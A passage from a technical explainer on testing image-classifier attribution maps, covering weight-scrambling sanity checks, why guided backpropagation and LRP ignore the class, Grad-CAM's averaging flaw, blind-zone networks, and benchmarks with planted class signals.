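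Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the scrambling progressed, so these two methods passed. Removal methods can also pass. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), maps made by learning which regions to mask became less similar to the originals as more layers were scrambled.

Guided backpropagation failed the test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues overstated the failure when they reported that these maps did not change on any network, however many layers they scrambled. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical when the scrambling reached the early layers. Their own guided backpropagation maps still did not change when they scrambled the last layer, which is enough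 to fail the test because the last layer determines the class.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling. The measures that ignore signs stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately, a change that a person who looked only at the outline would have missed.

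The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In an image of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0 and so is 0 in the map, which makes the digit's shape appear whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result.

### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

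In a second experiment, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they gave the reassigned label for more than 95% of those images. Such a network can only memorise which image has which label, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

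Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of the digit, and integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed its shape. An analyst could easily mistake these for maps of a working classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If a map stays the same, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

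Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one filter of 3 × 3 pixels. The network slides the filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions that cover it gave a positive result. In an area of uniform brightness, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

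Such a map can look reasonable because people often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges. In the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues show two guided backpropagation maps of a child's skeletal X-ray, one for a network trained to estimate bone age and one for the same network with random weights. The maps are almost indistinguishable, although the bug may have affected this comparison too.

### How guided backpropagation restores the image

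Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation gives a clear picture even when the weights are random. Their simplest network has one layer of random filters and one layer of random weights that turns the filters' outputs into class scores. A filter w is active on a small image patch y if w · y, the sum of the products of their values, is positive. For each patch, a gradient map adds up the active filters, multiplying each by its weight v in the last layer:

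Σ v × w, summed over the filters with w · y > 0

In a plain gradient, v is negative as often as it is positive, so the terms cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative values of v to zero, leaving only the terms with positive v. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all point at least slightly towards the patch. Their sideways parts cancel in the sum, which then points towards the patch. The map therefore approximately reproduces the photograph, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

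The approximation needs many filters relative to the patch size. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that bringing the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters. The effect almost disappears without small patches. A network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

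Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so guided backpropagation restores the edges and leaves out uniform areas. Later convolutional layers filter out more of the background. The result is a clean drawing of, say, a cat. It depends on the trained weights but hardly at all on the class, even though it looks like a good explanation of "tabby cat". Nie and colleagues used the VGG network to make maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two guided backpropagation maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

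### How propagation rules lose the last layers

Other methods share this problem with guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that replace the ordinary gradient with their own rules for working backwards through the network, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All except DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, produced maps that did not depend on the later layers.

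They proved why this happens for a widely used LRP rule. The rule passes relevance back in proportion to each unit's positive contribution, so it never multiplies by a negative number. Suppose each layer has two units. The rule sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit of the layer below and 30% to the second. It sends 40% of the second unit's relevance to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table traces two maps through the layers. The "cat" map starts with all the relevance at the first unit, and the "dog" map starts with all of it at the second.

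| Layers passed | "Cat" map | "Dog" map | Difference in first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

The difference shrinks to three tenths of its size with each layer, and after ten layers it is less than 0.00001. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting point into the same pattern. Only the overall brightness can still differ, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling the map.

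Trained networks behaved in the same way. Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs and compared each map for the true class with a map for a random class. For the methods that lose information, the two maps were nearly identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

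DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT lost the information too. An LRP rule that doesn't separate positive from negative contributions also avoids the problem, because on common networks it is equivalent to gradient × input. LRP methods therefore can't be judged as a group. A popular compromise uses this rule in the last layers and the separating rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG, the resulting maps changed with the class, but mainly in the strength of whole areas rather than in which details were marked.

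Methods that average plain gradients, such as SmoothGrad, don't lose information in this way. Neither do methods that use only the network's outputs, such as occlusion, SHAP and prediction difference analysis.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed the problem sooner because most test photographs contain a single object. If the picture shows only a cat, a map that marks the cat for every class looks right for "cat". They also think the problem may matter less when a scan contains no conflicting evidence, as in their example of Alzheimer's disease.

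The proof by Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one theory for both cases. It attributes the insensitivity to the way these methods align the map with the input image at each layer, and predicts that the map will change if altering the weights breaks this alignment. The theory needs milder assumptions than the proof, but it doesn't make the maps more faithful.

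### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even a faithful method can produce similar maps before and after a network is scrambled. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a map for a random network may mark it too because there is nothing else to respond to. Many ImageNet photographs have the same weakness because they show one centred object.

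They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. This network's guided backpropagation map of a digit clearly differed from a random network's map.

In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name what was added and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They then put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. This network was about 77% accurate. Its gradient and guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso,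 while the maps for an untrained network marked both pictures.

These experiments are good evidence that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, although the paper shows only example maps and does not measure how often they were right. The results don't contradict Nie and colleagues, who found that the trained convolutional layers decide which patches reach the map. If a network's task depends only on the espresso, those layers can learn to filter out the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network. Guided backpropagation can distinguish between networks without being able to show why a network chose "cat" over "dog".

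*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the network's weights, but noted that the results depend on how the random weights used in the test are drawn.

### What scrambling leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two tests that disagree. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that scramble the network's weights. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph with blurred copies, the same methods clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Five of the paper's six authors had helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their arguments independently.

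One argument concerns noise. SSIM multiplies two factors, and the second is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, σ_AB is zero on average and the SSIM is close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues reported an average SSIM below 0.001 for pairs of random maps. An SSIM this low counts as an excellent result, so a method that produced random maps would pass the test. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their advantage may come from the noise rather than from their sensitivity to the weights.

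The other argument is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the score can't depend on that patch whatever the upper layers are, so the map must give it zero both before and after the scrambling. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. For example, one group of units may be at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If all the units get random weights and the more active group's total contribution is positive, then by the formula of Binder and colleagues, the less active group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

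Scrambling a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. An attribution map that changed completely after this scrambling would have misrepresented the network.

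Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether the map responds to the weights, and that a bigger change is not a better result. They also report Sundararajan and Taly's finding that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This finding agrees with the signed rank correlations of Adebayo and colleagues.

These results, including its good result in the blurring test, don't show that guided backpropagation is sensitive to the class. In a photograph of one object, a map that merely traces the object's edges ranks the object above the background, and blurring the object lowers the score. The map would give the same ranking for any other class, but the test uses only one class per photograph. Repeating the test on photographs with two objects, once for each class, would reveal the fault.

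### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the scrambling test with a smooth version that makes two changes. It reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, and it scrambles from the first layer upwards so that the early layers can't preserve the old pattern. With less noise, gradient maps looked less sensitive to scrambling than before, while the results for guided backpropagation and one LRP rule barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the advantage of gradients, but not most of the gap.

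The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures each map's entropy, which is high if the pixels take many different values about equally often and low if most have nearly the same value. The score is

(entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive score means the map became more disordered when the network lost all its learned weights. This version ranked guided backpropagation above gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known results of 2018.

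The reversal may have little to do with faithfulness. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation restores the fine detail of the whole image when the network's weights are random, but only parts of the image when the weights are trained. The map from random weights has more varied values and so probably a higher entropy. Guided backpropagation could then score well because it copies the image. Hedström and colleagues did not test this explanation.

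They included random maps as a control. The efficient version correctly ranked these maps lower than the original test did, but in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or an LRP rule even lower than the random maps. They also scored the reliability of all three tests by checking whether results stay similar under small disturbances and change under large ones. The highest score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In each of 16 comparisons, one of the new versions scored higher than the original, though sometimes by much less than the variation between runs.

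Scrambling the whole network changed the maps from every tested method at least somewhat. All the methods pass by the yes-or-no standard of Binder and colleagues, so the test can't help anyone choose among them.

### Shifting every pixel by a constant

The second demand is that a map should stay the same when the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test of this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They add the same constant image m to every input and adjust the network to compensate. If the first layer computes Wx + b, the adjusted network uses b − Wm in place of b:

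W(x + m) + b − Wm = Wx + b

Software can change how it stores brightness, for example from a scale of 0 (black) to 1 (white) to a scale of −1 to 0. If a second network has a layer adjusted to offset this change, every later layer receives the same values as in the original network, so both networks give the same score for every photograph.

An image with two pixels, the first white and the second black, shows what happens to the maps. The original network's score is 2 × first pixel + 3 × second pixel. On the new scale, the adjusted network adds 5 to this sum.

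| | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline black | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Gradient × input gives all the credit to the white pixel on a scale where 0 means black, and to the black pixel on a scale where 0 means white, although the picture and the score are the same. Integrated gradients does the same if its baseline is always 0. The result 0, −3 correctly compares the picture with a white image, in which the second pixel would have added 3 points, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret it. The problem disappears if the baseline is black on both scales.

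Occlusion has the same problem if the software fills the removed region with zeros. Prediction difference analysis avoids it because it fills the region with values from real images on the same scale as the input.

Guided backpropagation passes this test because the shift changes neither the weights nor which units are active. An edge detector also passes, because adding the same brightness everywhere does not move the edges. So meeting the second demand is not evidence that a method meets the first. People have also deliberately changed maps without changing the predictions.

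### What a pass means

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the scrambling test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. If a method passes, its maps depend on the network's weights, but they may not mark the regions the network uses.

The farm classifier from earlier computes the score 4 × tag + 1 × head + 0 × body. Suppose a faulty method mixes up the regions and gives the tag 1, the head 0 and the body 4. Scrambling the three weights changes this map as much as it changes the correct one, so the method passes the test even though it marks the unused body most strongly in every photograph.

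Researchers still sometimes infer too much when a method passes such a test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer with built-in attribution maps and finds that scrambling its weights changes the maps considerably. The paper says this suggests that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts as fully passing the 2018 tests, can still mark parts of an image that the network cannot use.

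## Networks that cannot see part of the image

If a researcher cuts every connection through which part of an image could affect the class score, any credit assigned to that part in an attribution map is false. The researcher then has a small piece of the missing ground truth from the network's connections alone, without working out what the network does with the rest of the image.

The test detects only this error. A map that marks nothing in the blind zone may still mark the wrong regions elsewhere or leave out regions that the network uses. Removal methods such as occlusion and prediction difference analysis pass by design. Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to pass, even though it passed the tests that scramble a network's weights.

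### The averaging step in Grad-CAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the way Grad-CAM weights the activation maps, the small grids from a late layer. For each grid Aᶠ, the method averages the gradient of the logit s into a single weight:

αᶠ = average of ∂s/∂Aᶠ over all cells

Grad-CAM = Σ αᶠ × Aᶠ

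The sum runs over all the learned patterns f. The averaging is the problem, because a network may use a pattern in one place but not in another.

The smallest example has one activation map with two cells, both with an activation of 2. The final layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, so the score is 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, (1, 0), to get a weight of 0.5, then multiplies each activation by that weight. Both cells therefore get a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the second has no effect on the score.

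Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM = Σ ∂s/∂Aᶠ × Aᶠ, cell by cell

In the example, it correctly gives (2, 0). The table adds two more cases, with the totals before the software removes negative values.

| Activations | Final weights | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
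| 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 4 | 2, 2 | 6, −2 |
| 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

If two cells have weights of 3 and −1, Grad-CAM marks the cell that counts against the class as strongly as the one that counts for it. If the weights are 1 and −1, they average to zero, so the map is blank even though the first cell alone contributes 3 points.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to show correctly which cells the network uses if the map uses the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows it. (In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input.) The numbers in the map are then the same products that the fully connected layer adds up, so they sum to the logit minus a constant.

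Many common networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, average each activation map into one number before the fully connected layer. All the cells of an activation map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients has no effect, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for a ResNet therefore doesn't have this fault. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to show the regions that the network uses.

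To measure how much the two methods differ, Draelos and Carin used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that skip the averaging before the final layer. They trained these networks further on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with objects from 20 classes. On the ResNet, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the final layer's products ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was 0 in every class by definition, because those products are the HiResCAM map.

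They also showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object, although it is the less faithful of the two. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

The error can also make a network look worse than it is. In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network was using the wrong organ.

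### A VGG network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether Grad-CAM makes this mistake on a realistic network. They began with a proof about a simple untrained one, which has a convolutional layer with V filters, a pooling layer and a single fully connected layer. All its weights are random, except that the weights for the lower half of the pooled activation maps are zero. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

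(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/(16π)) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

The activation maps have h × w cells before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and τ² is the variance of the random weights. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the image patch that the position responds to.

This expression does not depend on whether the position is in the upper half or the blind lower half. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it doubles if the patch becomes twice as bright. It also rises with the number of filters, because the first factor grows from 8 for 100 filters to 19 for 400.

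The theorem is less damaging to Grad-CAM than it may sound. With random weights, the total at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. The average over many random networks must therefore be positive, but in any one network Grad-CAM has about a 50% chance of leaving a given position unmarked. More seriously, the calculation treats the two halves of the image alike.

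Training might have removed the problem, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues next trained a modified VGG network on ImageNet. They took out its last pooling layer, which left activation maps of 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Each cell responds to pixels well outside its own square, so the upper five rows still carry information from further down the image. They traced the connections back through the layers and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the score at all.

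This network classified 66.5% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. According to the researchers, the loss is small because most objects in ImageNet are near the centre of the picture.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture per kind of animal in each set. Each picture has one animal in the part that the network can use and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These pictures have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce scenes of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them to fit the blind zone.

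Their measure compares the size of the map's values inside the blind zone with their size overall:

μ = √(sum of squares in the bottom 54 rows) / √(sum of squares in the whole map)

A map with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224) = 0.49, or 49 when multiplied by 100 as in the table. Because the scores involve square roots, a single map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its sum of squares in the blind zone, not 22.7%.

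| Method | How it weights the activation maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | Score after masking the image with each activation map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the score without each activation map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, scaled by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
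| Grad-CAM++ | Average of rescaled positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that give the best score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern of activation, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM wrongly assigned credit to the blind zone. EigenCAM did worse than a uniform map. The other scores are below 49, but this may be because the bottom strip of a picture activates fewer patterns, rather than because the methods partly detected the blind zone. Maps of the unmasked network for the same pictures would have been a useful control.

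The result for Opti-CAM is also evidence about deletion tests. Opti-CAM multiplies the image by its map and searches for the map that gives the highest class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned this search to achieve a low average drop, but Opti-CAM still put more credit in the blind zone than Grad-CAM did. The map's values there do not affect the score, so the search can maximize the score without lowering them.

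HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero for the nine masked rows of cells. For the same reason, it also omits pixels that the network can use. Its enlarged map is always blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% is unused. The other 37% can affect the class score by activating cells higher up, but it never gets any credit. Draelos and Carin's guarantee would not have prevented this even for a network with a single fully connected layer, because it applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer rather than to pixels. The blind-zone score does not reflect the omission, since even a map with a single bright pixel in the top row would score zero.

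### Grids of disconnected photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) applied the same idea to a wider range of methods. They arranged photographs in two-by-two grids, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. An existing test, the grid pointing game, passes the whole grid through an ordinary network and measures what share of a map's positive credit falls on the photograph whose class the map explains. A map that spreads its credit evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and one that places all of it on the correct photograph scores 1.

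A low score in this game doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, since the network can use all four photographs. In one example, two breeds of dog were in opposite corners, and occlusion marked both dogs when explaining the class of only one. The map was right, because features of the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's class.

In a stricter test called DiFull, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification layer. The other three photographs then form a blind zone for that layer, without the side effects of covering them with a constant colour. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to detect methods that mark a class wherever it appears.

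This test used 2,000 maps per method, made with VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The table shows the results for each method at its usual layer.

| Method | Credit in the disconnected photographs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient × input, integrated gradients | Almost none | The gradient there is zero |
| Occlusion | Very little | Some patches straddle a border |
| Layer-CAM | Almost none | It doesn't average over an activation map |
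| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, AblationCAM | Marks the second photograph of the same class | One weight for the whole activation map |
| RISE | Noisy maps for about half of the grids | Unused pixels share random masks with used ones |

Guided backpropagation does almost perfectly on this test because no signal can travel backwards through a missing connection. Passing the test means little, though, because the method's maps hardly depend on which class is being explained when an image contains several. RISE's poor result may be partly due to the measure, which counts all positive credit even though only the differences between RISE's values are informative.

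Grad-CAM fails here for the same reason as in the two-cell example. The gradient is zero in three of the four photographs, but Grad-CAM applies the averaged weight to all of them, so it also marks a second photograph that has the same patterns. On an ordinary ResNet-18, which averages over the whole grid before classifying, the weight would be right for every cell. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can mark unused regions, but not how often it does so on commonly used networks. A less artificial version, in which neighbouring photographs can have some influence near their borders, gave similar results.

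Methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM normally covers only the part after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods go back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input at the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM in the pointing game and didn't have Grad-CAM's fault on the disconnected grids. When applied at the pixels, the same two methods spread their positive credit almost evenly over all four photographs.

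Blurring the pixel-level maps helped a great deal. On VGG-11, integrated gradients with a wide blur did better in the pointing game than Grad-CAM at the last layer. But blurring also spread some credit across the borders of the disconnected photographs. For gradient × input, it did not help when the network had batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the values between layers.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended study, found the same trends in seven convolutional networks and also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One version of LRP outperformed every other method in the pointing game at every layer, and was almost perfect on the disconnected grids. To do this, it had to give much more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones, and it located the right photograph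 poorly when the weights were equal or nearly equal.

The successful version uses one of the rules that Sixt and colleagues had criticised for losing information about the class. The two findings are compatible because a mixture of rules like this one can still change the strength of whole areas, and the pointing game measures only that.

LRP has another weakness that the grids don't reveal. It can give different maps for two networks that have different layers but the same output for every image. Rao and colleagues show that changing a network's layers without changing its outputs can lead LRP to give high credit to pixels that have no influence on the output. They call their grid test necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't show whether the credit within the right photograph is in the right place.

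### Networks that add up regions

Some researchers have instead built networks in which the map is part of the calculation. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which cut the image into small overlapping patches and apply the same network to each patch separately. The network computes each patch's evidence for each class, and no patch can affect the evidence from another. The logit for a class is the average of its evidence over all patches, so the map of this evidence shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the logit.

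The restriction reduces accuracy less than one might expect. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet ranked the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The unmasked VGG network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached 90.4% on this measure. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for a ResNet-50.

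BagNets ignore how the parts of an object fit together. Five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. If several parts of an image are far enough apart, the effects of altering them add up in a BagNet's logit. Brendel and Bethge found that this was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. One number per region can fully describe how a BagNet combines its regions, but not how these deeper networks combine theirs.

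The researchers also used BagNet maps to decide which parts of a photograph to mask for other networks. After they masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 × 8 pixels, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave its leading class fell to 0.263 with a BagNet map, 0.379 with a DeepLIFT map and 0.492 with an integrated gradients map. The last two maps were made for ResNet-50 itself. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the networks rely on similar image regions. But the result is a problem for deletion tests, because the map that caused the largest drop describes the calculation of a different network. Masking whole squares may also favour maps made from patches over maps of scattered pixels.

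For any given image, a B-cos network instead reduces to a single linear function of the pixels. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives the map, whose values add up exactly to the class score. But changing one region may change the weights for all the others, so we can't tell from the map how the score would change.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced the Hindered Transformer, or HiT, a transformer that also classifies by adding up regions. In an ordinary vision transformer, the tokens of different patches exchange information at every layer, so a token soon reflects much more than its own patch. HiT blocks this exchange. At each layer, a separate class token collects a weighted sum of the patch tokens, and the network doesn't process that sum before the final classification. The logit is therefore a sum of contributions from individual patches.

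The larger HiT classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and a B-cos transformer of similar size classified 74.4% correctly. Ordinary transformers of that size reached 81.1% or 83.6%, depending on the training method. HiT's accuracy would have been only 71.5% without pooling, which merges neighbouring tokens by averaging them. The map divides the credit for a merged token equally among its patches, so a patch that contributed nothing can still receive credit. Merging tokens with a convolution instead raised the accuracy of a smaller version from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution mixes the patches in a way that makes their contributions harder to separate.

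HiT's contributions also depend on one another, because the class token's weights on the patches must add up to one. Suppose there are two patches with equal weights, worth 4 points and 0 points. The score is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and the map gives the patches 2 and 0. If we drop the second patch's token, the first gets all the weight and the score rises to 4. The second patch therefore lowered the score by 2 points, even though its value in the map was zero. The map correctly divides up the score for this image, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a patch.

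None of these maps shows which feature of a region the network responded to. A BagNet processes each patch with many layers, so it is as hard to find out why a patch counts as evidence for a class as it is in any other deep network. Brendel and Bethge had to collect the highest-scoring patches from many photographs to learn that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. The map for a single photograph would show this evidence only as a bright spot near the fish.

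## Images with a planted class signal

To test whether attribution maps mark the regions a network uses, researchers plant a signal in the training data. They alter the images or labels so that a chosen feature predicts the class, then train a network on them. They add the feature to test images or remove it to check that the network relies on it, and then see whether the maps mark it. Networks with a blind zone can't be used for this test because they only reveal when a map marks a region that cannot matter.

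In a simple version, a researcher could label each farm photograph "cow" or "sheep" by tossing a coin, whatever animal it shows, and paste a yellow ear tag onto every photograph labelled "cow". A network that classifies new photographs correctly must be using the tag, so a map that leaves out the tag is wrong.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random places on scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each pairing of 10 kinds of object with 10 kinds of scene, so the object gave no clue to the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Then they measured both networks' accuracy on pictures with the object or the scene missing.

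| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the object network depends on the objects, while the scene network does not need them. The object should therefore receive more attribution in the object network's map than in the scene network's map. Among the methods that produce maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, followed by SmoothGrad.

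In a second experiment, the researchers varied how informative a pasted dog was. They trained ten scene networks on images with a dog in every bamboo forest and in zero to nine of the other scene classes. For the network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. For the network trained with dogs in every class, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The credit that Grad-CAM gave the dog closely tracked this decline in its effect on accuracy. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges for every network. Even the network that relied most on the dog still correctly classified 78% of the bamboo forests without it, so this experiment shows which networks' maps should give the dog more credit, but not how much.

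Yang and Kim also tested whether attribution methods credit a region that barely affects the output. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network gave almost the same logits for the scene with the dog as without it, then compared the region's credit in the two pictures. Every method tested except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much more credit with the dog than without it in over 80% of the pictures.

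This last test can mark a faithful map as wrong. If a cow's head and its ear tag are each enough to produce a score of 4, adding the tag to a picture that already shows the head leaves the score at 4. But the tag's Shapley value rises from 0 to 2, because the network responds to the tag. A removal method that replaced the whole region at once would always pass the test, because the two pictures start with the same score and become identical when the region is replaced, so the score changes by the same amount in both.

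### Labels assigned by a coin toss

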